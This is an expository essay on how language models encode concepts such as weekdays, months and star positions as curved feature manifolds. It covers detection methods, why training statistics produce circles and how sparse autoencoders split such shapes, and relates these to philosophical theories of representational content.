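# Structural representation and the content of geometric feature manifolds

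## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial neural networks sometimes encode a concept as a shape. In the best-studied case, the days of the week, the activity patterns for Monday to Sunday lie in calendar order around a ring, so that Sunday is next to Monday. This happens inside some language models (networks trained to predict the next piece of a text). Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and similar rings for the months. Researchers call a shape of this kind a feature manifold, "manifold" being the mathematical word for a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Philosophers have long asked what makes an internal state of a brain or a machine be about something. Some answer that a state can be about a thing by sharing a structure with it, roughly as a map does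 with a country.

An idealised ring keeps the arithmetic simple. Number the days from d = 0 for Monday to d = 6 for Sunday, and put each one on a circle of radius 1 at the angle 2πd/7, so that its coordinates are

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

One day is then a step of about 51.4 degrees. Monday sits at (1, 0) and Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78). The straight-line distance is 0.87 between neighbouring days, 1.56 between days two apart, and 1.95 between days three apart. These distances hold across the weekend, so Sunday is exactly as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Engels and colleagues used the same coordinates as their target when they fitted a ring to the activity of Mistral 7B. In the actual activity, the points scatter, and the ring takes up only two of thousands of dimensions. Its radius also changes with how strongly the network represents a weekday, so the whole figure looks more like a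 cone than a circle.

What does the ring represent, and what does one point on it represent? The point at 51.4 degrees most obviously represents Tuesday, but it could also represent the word "Tuesday", the second place in any cycle of seven, or the remainder 1 after division by seven. Whoever labels the point "Tuesday" on a plot has chosen one of these interpretations. The question is whether anything about the network also determines which one is correct.

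### Activation space and the linear representation hypothesis

When a network processes an input, each unit in a layer takes a numerical value. The list of these values is a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. A direction in that space is an arrow from the origin. Multiplying an activation's coordinates by the arrow's, entry by entry, and adding the products gives how far the activation lies along the arrow. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in some recognisable part of this activity. Engels and colleagues define a feature more precisely as a function from some of the possible inputs to one or more numbers. Their simplest example takes a token (a word or piece of a word) that names an integer and returns the integer. That feature is one-dimensional, whereas the weekday ring needs two numbers for each day.

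Much work on the inside of language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) puts it as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one vector for each feature:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each v is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature on the current input. Engels and colleagues point out that the hypothesis has historically contained two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, so its values all lie along a line. The second is that activations are sparse sums, so only a few of the strengths differ from zero on any given input. Sparseness lets a network represent far more features than it has dimensions, provided that the directions are nearly perpendicular and seldom interfere. The weekday ring counts against the first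 claim but not the second. The revised hypothesis that Engels and colleagues propose keeps the sum but allows some features to have more than one dimension. The weekday feature contributes two numbers and two vectors to the sum, while an ordinary feature contributes one of each.

The word "linear" has caused a good deal of confusion here. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, Chris Olah conceded that the team's earlier definition had conflated features being one-dimensional with features behaving linearly in the mathematical sense, which he took to mean that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling up. He thought linearity was the much deeper property. A ring can have it, because scaling a point on the ring traces a ray from the centre, and the ray keeps one meaning at different intensities.

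A ring also permits linear readout. Each day can be scored by how far it lies along the direction that points at Tuesday: 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, −0.22 for Thursday and Sunday, and −0.90 for Friday and Saturday. A later part of the network can detect Tuesday by checking whether the score exceeds, say, 0.8. One direction is therefore enough to answer a yes-or-no question about one day, but not to represent the whole week, because the days in each of those pairs get the same score. Tilting the direction slightly breaks the ties but puts the days in the wrong order. No line can keep every day next to both its neighbours, because the days at its two ends would each have a neighbour on only one side.

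Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional feature as genuine only if no rotation of the plane splits it into two parts that vary independently or that never occur together. By this standard, the ring is more than two ordinary features, a cosine and a sine, that happen to occur together. A cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, and a cosine of 0.62 leaves only two possible sines. Their test is statistical, which they list among its limitations. Olah was less sure that the distinction is sharp. He thought it plausible that any multidimensional feature can be redescribed as a collection of one-dimensional ones, and that the question is which description is more natural.

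### Vehicle, content and error

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes representations as physical things with meaning. The physical thing is the vehicle, and the object, property or condition it is about is its content. In the written sentence "Roses are red", the ink marks are the vehicle and the content is that roses are red. In the weekday case, the vehicle could be either the single activation that a given text produces or the whole arrangement of seven possible activations to which it belongs.

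Researchers can agree on a vehicle and still disagree about its content. Shea gives the example of mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another act. Researchers disagree about whether these cells represent the other animal's goal or only its pattern of movement. Shea notes that such disputes often go beyond disagreement about what the cells respond to and what behaviour they produce.

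Content matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the case of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the target, the thing that the mental state is aimed at on that occasion. The content is *cat*, and the mismatch between the two is misrepresentation. Suppose that a text mentions Wednesday and the network's activation lands at 51.4 degrees. The network has made an error if the point there means Tuesday, but not if it means "Tuesday or Wednesday".

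Experiments on the network can only partly decide between those, according to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation that correlates with an input a representation. Philosophers tend to require both that the state carry information about what it represents and that the system use that information. To test whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, one can train a simple classifier to read grammatical number from the activations, then remove that information and see whether the model starts getting its verbs wrong. But a model could pass both tests even if the activation were not the kind of state that can be *incorrect* about grammatical number. To establish that it is, Millière and Buckner argue, one needs a theory of what the state is supposed to track.

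The standard example of why this is hard is the frog, which snaps its tongue at flies and also at other small dark things that move past. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap. On a crude causal theory, that state represents whatever causes it. Flies cause it, but a passing pellet can too, so its content is *fly or pellet*, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to anything else that triggers the state, so the theory leaves no room for error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement).

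The usual repair is to say that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and that natural selection or learning fixes the function. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this does not narrow down the content enough. If nearly all the small dark moving things in the frog's pond were flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things benefited ancestral frogs equally. Defenders replied that selection depends on what caused survival. Hearts both pump and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so only pumping is their function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this reply works less well for frogs, because ancestral frogs got their food by detecting small dark moving things, and both the detecting and the feeding helped them survive.

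So the content could still be *fly*, *frog food* or *small dark moving thing*, and each would make the frog wrong in different cases. Shea would choose the nutritious flying object, on the grounds that a correlation with that object explains the frog's success without any further correlation. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, replies that the frog exploits all the correlations equally, and that the preference for the shortest explanation is the theorist's, not the frog's. If she is right, there may be no fact about the frog that makes one of these contents *the* content. Content is determinate when there is such a fact.

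Determinacy alone is easy to achieve. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga repeats a joke example from the philosopher Karen Neander, a theory on which every mental state means "Today is Tuesday". That theory would leave nothing undetermined, but it would be terrible. A good account has to deliver a single content that is also believable.

### Domain, item and precision

The worry about indeterminacy in the weekday ring is three separate worries, and resolving one need not resolve the others. An unlettered clock dial with twelve marks illustrates them. The dial might show hours or months. Someone who knows that it shows hours may still not know which mark is twelve. Someone who knows both may still not know whether a hand between two marks means half past or only that the mechanism is slow.

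The coordinates of the idealised ring don't determine which domain it represents. The ring fits the seven days, but it fits the seven letter-names of musical notes equally well, since G leads back to A, and also the remainders after division by seven. A similar problem appears in the frog literature. Artiga distinguishes candidates at different points along the causal path to a state (the insect, or the pattern of light it throws on the eye) from candidates that are different properties of the same thing (its being nutritious, or its being black). For a language model, the words of the text occupy the place in the causal path that light occupies for the frog. A network that has only ever received text is connected to Tuesdays through the word "Tuesday", so it is unclear whether its ring is about the days or about how the words are used.

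If the days of the week are represented by evenly spaced points on a ring, the ring's shape alone does not determine which day each point stands for. If every point is reassigned to the following day, so that Monday's point now stands for Tuesday, the distances between days stay the same and each day keeps its neighbours. So if the point at 51.4 degrees stands for Tuesday rather than Friday, something besides the shape must make it so.

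**Precision.** Suppose the point stands for Tuesday. It might stand for the whole day, noon on that day, or some vaguer region of the week. The distinction matters for activations that fall between the seven points. If angle measures time continuously, an hour is about 2.1 degrees, and an activation at 60 degrees represents a time four hours later than one at 51.4 degrees. If the ring only sorts inputs into seven days, both activations represent Tuesday, and the angle between them doesn't represent a difference in time.

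### Labels or a map

One answer to the question about the ring is to label every direction. A researcher breaks activations down into a long list of directions, now usually with a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that learns such a list), looks at which inputs activate each direction most, and describes what those inputs have in common. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* sketches the ideal outcome as perhaps 100 million features, each with a short description in words. Every activation would be a combination of a few features, and it wouldn't matter where each direction lies as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular. The weekday ring then becomes separate entries for Monday, Tuesday and so on. An activation represents Tuesday because it lies along the direction with that label, and the direction has the label because texts about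 Tuesday activate it. Anyone can check a label against new text. Olah's rays give the approach some support even where features are curved, because a researcher who cares about one property fixed in advance can still find a direction for it.

The other answer is to map the whole shape onto a domain, so that a point gets its content from its place in the ring. The activations for consecutive days are next to each other, those for other days are farther apart, and the point at 51.4 degrees represents Tuesday because that is where Tuesday falls when the week is laid over the ring. Egan cites a biological case that Shea discusses. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire at a particular location, cells for nearby locations tend to fire together, and the rat uses this pattern to work out a route. This answer appeals to people because it accounts for the order of the days. Apollo Research says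 the interesting discovery about the weekday ring was that the seven directions come in sequence, not that they lie close together. If one shuffled the seven points around the ring and moved each label with its point, the list of labels would be identical to the old one, but the mapping from the ring to the week would be wrong almost everywhere.

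## How curved features are found, and why training produces them

Any two numbers can go on the axes of a plot, so a picture of a ring doesn't establish that a network has a two-dimensional feature. The rotation test that Engels and colleagues use instead has an exact form. They allow any rotation and shift of the coordinates, and then divide the coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes gives the joint probability of a and b either of two forms, and irreducible if none does. In the separable form, a carries no information about b:

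p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

Their example is the latitude and longitude of places that a text names. In the mixture form, b stays at zero for a share w of the inputs, and those inputs don't overlap with the rest:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b).

The symbol δ(b) means that b is zero with probability 1. Breed of dog would take this form if each breed had its own axis, since a text about a poodle would have a value of zero on the other axes.

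Activations are too noisy to meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. Their separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two axes of a plane across 1,000 rotations. Mutual information is the number of bits that one coordinate provides about the other, so two independent features would score 0. On the idealised ring, with all seven days equally likely, identifying a day takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. At the least informative rotation, six of the days each share a coordinate with one other day, so one more bit is needed to identify any of those six. The index is therefore 2.81 − 6/7 ≈ 1.95 bits.

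The mixture index is the largest share of activations that lie in a thin band around some straight line. On the idealised ring, a thin band contains at most two of the seven days, or 29 per cent. If two features never occurred together, every point would lie on one of two perpendicular lines, and a band along the line with more points would contain at least half of them. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

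Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidates. Training penalises an SAE for having many directions active at once, so it tends to learn many similar directions in the plane of a ring rather than two that are both active at most points. Engels and colleagues grouped directions by the angles between them, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting cloud of points. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combines the two indices.

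These rankings are weaker evidence than they look. Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three shapes by eye, and another way of combining the indices dropped the months to 105th. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the other high scorers were features nobody had managed to interpret. A high score means that a cloud of points doesn't split, but it doesn't identify what the points stand for.

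### Fitting a proposed shape

Researchers who have a domain in mind can start from its labels. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They reduced the activations to their 64 leading principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve built from short polynomial pieces, through the averages. The weekdays and months gave closed loops, and the letters of the alphabet and people's ages gave open curves. Because the researcher chooses the order in which the curve visits the averages, evidence of calendar order has to come from the positions of the averages rather than from the fact that the curve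 runs from Monday to Sunday.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, skip the averaging and make the shape itself the hypothesis. They first write down how far apart any two values would be if the shape were right. For a circle of radius 1, the distance is

2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)),

where δ is the gap between the values as a fraction of the cycle. Monday and Thursday have a gap of 3/7, which gives 1.95, as on the idealised ring. If the days lay on a line instead, Sunday would be six times as far from Monday as Tuesday is. The method then looks for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces the proposed distances, and scores the result on activations that it held back:

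stress = Σ (distance found − distance proposed)² / Σ (distance proposed)².

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes across models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, counting lower stress as a better fit. A circle generally fitted the dates of the year best, and a line with a logarithmic scale fitted lengths of time. That scale may be an artefact, because the lengths they chose were themselves logarithmically spaced. The best shape also depended on the question. When a prompt gave three people's birthdays and asked which of them was born in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a circle.

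Shuffled labels gave a bad fit, so the method doesn't find circles everywhere. But different shapes often scored almost the same, and Tiblias and colleagues had to resample their data 500 times to determine which fit best. They suggest that there may be no single preferred shape, and that a model may hold several and use whichever suits the task. If so, the shape of the feature is indeterminate even before we ask what that shape represents.

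### Distance along the curve, and the gaps in it

On the idealised ring, the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the number of days. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that the distance to compare with the concept is the one along the curve. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values together with a distance between any two of them. They assume a continuous one-to-one match between values and directions in activation space. They also assume that, for values close together, the cosine of the angle between two directions falls as the squared distance between the values grows:

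cosine = g(distance²), with g(0) = 1 and negative slope g′(0).

For two arrows of length 1, the squared straight-line distance between their tips is 2 − 2 · cosine. For a small step, this is about −2g′(0) times the squared distance in the concept, so each small step in activation space is √(−2g′(0)) times the matching step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives their theorem that lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the concept. On the idealised ring, the constant is 2π/7, or about 0.90 a day, so Thursday is 2.69 from Monday along the circle.

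The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 show that a map can have the right order but the wrong scale. Modell and colleagues found the years in nearly perfect order along a curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the distances along the curve didn't match the number of years between dates, because recent years lay farther apart. When they instead measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.99. However, they chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, and a match is easier to get when researchers can choose the metric afterwards.

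The theorem requires a continuous path of values along which to measure distance. If a feature has only seven possible values, the same assumptions give seven separate points, and "distance along the curve" is undefined until someone chooses a curve through them. Infinitely many closed curves pass through the same seven averages, and the spline is one smooth choice. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the further belief that points all along the curve represent meaningful values. Their experiments on weekdays favour seven discrete states. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports a related problem with months, where a spline through the labelled averages passed through regions with few real activations.

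An average can be misleading too, because there might be no activations near it. For example, if the word "May" produces one cluster of activations as a month and another as a verb, the average of all these activations falls between the clusters.

### From curves to a sphere

Most of the reported shapes are lines or loops. In an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, Modell and colleagues found that colour names lie around a loop in the order of the colour wheel. They also re-examined the weekday and month rings of Mistral 7B in three dimensions, and found that the rings look tidy from above but weave up and down. The shape of the years in GPT-2 depends on the view too. Engels and colleagues describe it as circular, Tiblias and colleagues as a U, and Modell and colleagues as a winding timeline.

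*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) reports a feature that needs a curved surface. In July 2026, the researchers gave seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 others such as the Crab Nebula. They fitted a linear map from the eight leading principal components of the activations to the objects' positions on a sphere, and tested it by predicting each object's position from a fit to the other 187. In every model except OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the map accounted for up to 65–85 per cent of the variance in position at the best layers, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A random guess would typically be 90 degrees off, and a constellation has a typical radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

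A linear map onto a sphere could also succeed if the models represented a flat star chart, since positions on the two are strongly correlated. One of the chart's coordinates, the celestial equivalent of longitude, jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared the distances between activations with the distances that each coordinate would produce, and the coordinate with the jump contributed nothing. They also looked for a three-dimensional map that included each star's distance, and found no consistent sign of one.

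Berdnikov and Liokumovich believe the sky sphere is the first irreducible feature found that is both curved and more than one-dimensional. But Tiblias and colleagues had already found that a sphere fitted the activations for cities modestly better than a flat map or a cylinder did, so the sky sphere may only be the most thoroughly tested case. The sky sphere also almost vanished from the leading components when the sentences were about other subjects, such as an object's age or its discoverer. When asked directly, the models that can reason before answering gave the coordinates of most stars to within one degree, which is far more accurate than the sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the sphere is for.

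### Why weekday statistics draw a circle

Networks of different designs, trained by different companies, end up with similar rings. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to the text. They work with word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers, one list for each word. Older methods such as word2vec learn them purely from how often words occur near each other. The relevant quantity for words i and j is roughly

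M(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ],

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two occur together and P(i) P(j) is what chance would give. An entry of 0.6 means that the pair occurs together nearly twice as often as chance.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result that word2vec-like methods learn the leading eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. A word's coordinates are its entries in these scaled eigenvectors.

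Now suppose that how often two weekdays occur together depends only on how many days apart they are. Take some made-up values of M: 1.0 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart, and 0.1 for days three apart. The first three rows of the matrix are then

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mon | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
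| Tue | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each row is the one above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Its eigenvectors are sines and cosines whatever the numbers are, because of a school identity:

cos(x + y) + cos(x − y) = 2 cos(y) cos(x).

Give every day d the value cos(2πd/7). A row of the matrix weights the day m places later and the day m places earlier equally. By the identity, their two values add up to the day's own value times 2 cos(2πm/7), and that factor is the same for every day. So the matrix multiplies the whole list by one constant:

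1.0 + 2(0.6 × 0.623 − 0.3 × 0.223 − 0.1 × 0.901) ≈ 1.43.

The same argument works for the sine, with the same constant, and for waves that complete two or three cycles a week. That accounts for all seven eigenvectors.

| Pattern over the week | Eigenvalue | Radius of the ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same value every day | 3.00 | none |
| One cycle (cosine and sine) | 1.43, twice | 0.64 |
| Two cycles (cosine and sine) | 0.32, twice | 0.30 |
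| Three cycles (cosine and sine) | 0.25, twice | 0.27 |

Subtracting the average of the seven points removes the constant pattern. The leading pair of patterns that remains accounts for 72 per cent of the remaining variance and gives each day the coordinates 0.64 cos(2πd/7) and 0.64 sin(2πd/7), which form a smaller version of the idealised ring. The faster waves push the points off the plane of the ring, so a ring produced this way should look wavy in three dimensions, as the rings of Mistral 7B do.

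In this derivation, the symmetry produces the circle, and the days fall in calendar order around it because closer days occur together more often. Suppose instead that days two apart had the 0.6, days three apart the 0.3, and neighbouring days the 0.1. The matrix would still be circulant, and the leading pair would still give a circle of the same size, but days two apart would now be next to each other on it. Monday, for example, would sit between Wednesday and Saturday.

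Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months, historical years and US states, and found that M for months and years does depend mainly on the gap in time. A sequence with two ends, such as the years, gives an open curve with ripples. The proof covers only word embeddings. Language models, which adjust a word's activation to its context, show similar shapes, but the evidence that the theory applies to them is that the predicted geometry matches the observed geometry.

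When Karkada and colleagues erased every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. The order could be recovered from the months' co-occurrences with other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the order, but number words were not. In their model, the time of year affects so many words that the leading eigenvalues become very large, and deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes the eigenvectors.

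### Why training keeps the circle

A network could in principle ignore these statistics and give every month a direction at right angles to all the others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show when it doesn't. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of which words appear in a passage through a narrow layer and then rebuild the list. With 10,000 words and far fewer dimensions, the directions for different words have to overlap, so each word's reconstruction picks up something from the others:

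rebuilt word i = own signal + Σ (overlap of i with j) × (word j).

Prieto and colleagues point out that the sum on the right can help when words are correlated, although the standard view treats it as noise that the network has to keep small or filter out. If "December" is in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to be there too, so an overlap between the two moves the reconstruction of "Christmas" toward the correct value.

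They isolated the effect with twelve artificial features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions available, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and used its nonlinearity to filter out the interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights in training, also favours the circle, because that arrangement takes a total squared weight of only about one per dimension, while filtering out interference takes about one per feature. Language models have many more features than dimensions and usually train with weight decay, which would explain why they represent the months in a circle. Correlation isn't the only possible source of such shapes. To account for structure that arises without correlation, Prieto and colleagues distinguish features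 that mark the presence of something from features that carry a value.

These explanations don't require any later process to use the circle. Months form a circle even in a table of word embeddings, which has no later layers. Prieto and colleagues got one directly from word counts, before training any network, by taking the two leading principal components for the twelve months. GPT-2 has a circle for weekdays, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions of the form "two days from Monday is", and guessing among the days would get about 7. Its circle could be a by-product of compressing text in which nearby days occur together. Testing whether a network uses its circle requires moving an activation to another position on the circle and checking whether the answer changes, as Engels and colleagues did in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

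## What labelling one direction at a time does to a curved feature

Researchers usually meet the weekday ring in pieces, because the standard tool for reading a network's activations, the SAE, returns a list of directions. It converts an activation x into a list of amounts z, one for each direction in its dictionary, and rebuilds the activation from those amounts:

z = ReLU(xW), rebuilt x = zD.

W is a learned matrix, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each row of D is a direction of length 1. Training looks for the W and D that minimise

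‖x − zD‖² + λR(z),

where the first term is the reconstruction error, R(z) is a penalty for using many directions at once, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A person or another language model then labels each direction from the passages of text that activate it most. There are two common tests of a label. Someone who has only the label can try to predict how active the direction will be on new text, or a researcher can add the direction to the network's activations (steering) and check whether the output moves towards the subject of the label. Apollo Research notes that labels do poorly on prediction. Even when a direction seems to have a single meaning, it is hard to find a description that fits most of the texts that activate the direction and few others, and harder still to find one that predicts how strongly a given text will activate it.

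This procedure assumes that a direction means whatever its activity covaries with. Philosophers call this kind of theory informational semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes an early version in Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which based content on an informational connection instead of on bare causation. Jerry Fodor later adopted the approach, which Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, summarise as the view that content is nothing more than causal or lawlike relations between words or brain states and the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* calls his position informational atomism, because it holds that the concept DOG has no parts and gets its content from its relation to dogs. SAE researchers happen to call their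 dictionary directions atoms, and they similarly label each one without considering where the others lie.

Dretske also appealed to function, as the usual response to the disjunction problem does. In labelling, the only substitute for function is the decision to look at the most active passages, which discards weaker activity whether or not it matters.

### Turning the axes

Suppose an SAE has learned the horizontal and vertical axes of the idealised ring. The first two columns of numbers give each day's position along them. The last two give the positions along the same axes after a turn of 20 degrees towards Tuesday.

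| | First axis | Second axis | First, turned | Second, turned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.70 | 0.72 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.54 | −0.84 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.32 | −0.95 |

An SAE's activations can't be negative, so the first axis is active only for Monday, Tuesday and Sunday. The passages that activate it most are all about Monday, so the obvious label is "Monday". But the direction is 62 per cent as active on texts about Tuesday as on texts about Monday, and a labeller who tests this might change the label to "Sunday to Tuesday". After the rotation, the values for Monday and Tuesday are close and Sunday's has halved, so a labeller would more likely write "start of the working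 week". The label for a direction pointing the opposite way would also change, from "Thursday and Friday" to "Friday".

Both pairs of axes describe the ring exactly. Tuesday's point is 0.62 of the first original axis plus 0.78 of the second, which is the same as 0.85 of the first turned axis plus 0.52 of the second. Turning the axes by any other angle would work as well, so infinitely many pairs describe the ring, and the labels change gradually with the angle. A researcher who trained two SAEs could get two different sets of labels without either being wrong.

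The penalty R(z) favours some directions over others. Suppose it adds up the amounts of each direction used, and the SAE has both axes and their opposites. The penalty for the seven days then totals 8.88 with the original axes and 8.93 with the turned ones, a difference of less than 1 per cent. With seven separate directions, one through each day, it would total only 7, because each day would need an amount of 1 from a single direction. A sparse dictionary therefore tends to replace the two axes with a direction for every day, and these directions are much easier to label.

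There is also a label that predicts all seven values on the first axis: "how close the day is to Monday, counting round the week". The turned axis needs "how close the day is to a moment about nine hours after Monday's point". These labels work because they describe each day by its place on the cycle, so whoever writes them has already matched the days of the week to positions on the ring.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

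Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what real SAEs do with curved features. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few shapes, which reduces to the linear representation hypothesis when every shape is a ray. An SAE *captures* a shape if one small group of directions, S, is enough for every point on it:

‖x − Σ zᵢDᵢ‖ ≤ ε, with i running over S.

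The group may contain no more directions than the flat space around the shape has dimensions. One number specifies a position on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so the limit is two.

The alternative to capture is *tiling*, where each direction covers a stretch of the shape and together they cover all of it. Bhalla and colleagues divide tiling into two kinds. In *shattering*, the stretches hardly overlap, and moving along the curve switches one direction off and the next one on, much as different place cells fire in turn when a rat crosses a room. In *dilution*, several redundant directions are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve.

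Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture is guaranteed. Let the shape lie in a flat space of k dimensions, and let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If

- exactly k of the dictionary's directions span that space,
- μ < 1/(2k − 1), and
- the reconstruction error on the shape is at most λ,

then those k directions alone reconstruct the shape with an error of at most a constant times λ. (This λ is an error bound, unlike the one in the training formula.) The proof compares the SAE's amounts with the exact amounts that the k directions would need. Both give nearly the same activation. Because the directions are close to perpendicular, two sets of amounts can do that only if the SAE puts very little weight outside the group, and dropping that weight then costs little. The bound on this weight contains the factor 1/(1 − (2k −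 1)μ), so the guarantee gets weaker as μ approaches its limit.

For a circle, k is 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so any two directions must be more than about 70.5 degrees apart. One direction per day puts neighbours only 51.4 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62, so the theorem does not apply to the dictionary that the sparsity penalty favours. The theorem also assumes an idealised procedure for choosing the amounts, one that allows negative values. With non-negative amounts, it takes at least three directions to reach every point of a ring around the origin, unless the SAE first shifts the ring to one side.

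Bhalla and colleagues then built a benchmark in which they knew the right answer. It used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. They placed these 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, made each data point by adding points from four of them, and trained SAEs with 512 directions. SAEs that could use the fewest directions at a time shared them among unrelated shapes. Those that could use many, up to 25, covered each stretch of a shape several times over. Capture was best when an SAE could use about four. That is surprisingly low, because four of these shapes together need about ten dimensions on average, so even the best SAE can't have fully captured all four for most data points.

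Bhalla and colleagues also trained five types of SAE on activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text, and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. They looked at nine features, including weekdays, years, colours, ages and temperatures. The reconstruction of a shape kept improving as they added directions well beyond the shape's number of dimensions, so the SAEs had not captured the shapes compactly. They classify this result as dilution. For weekdays, individual directions were selective for single days. For years, some directions responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others followed the decade.

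SAEs of different types learned directions that matched poorly, but when Bhalla and colleagues compared activity only on the points of one shape, the SAEs agreed closely. One would expect both results from the turned axes, because the training run and the type of SAE affect how the dictionary divides the ring but not how the days are arranged on it. Steering with one direction is also unreliable because a straight push tends to leave the curve.

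### Putting the pieces back together

A researcher with 32,768 labelled directions doesn't know in advance which of them belong to the same ring. Engels and colleagues grouped directions by the angles between them and found the weekdays in GPT-2. But angles are a poor guide to membership, because directions on the same ring can be close together or nearly opposite. On the idealised ring, the cosine between the directions for Monday and Tuesday is 0.62, and between those for Monday and Thursday it is −0.90.

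Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which directions are active together. They record each direction as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ).

hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is on overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how directions i and j depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the other directions, and it is zero if no such dependence remains. A group that captures a shape has positive couplings, because its members are active together. A shattered ring has negative couplings, because a text that turns on the "Tuesday" direction turns off the "Friday" one. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. A clustering algorithm then groups directions with strong couplings of either sign.

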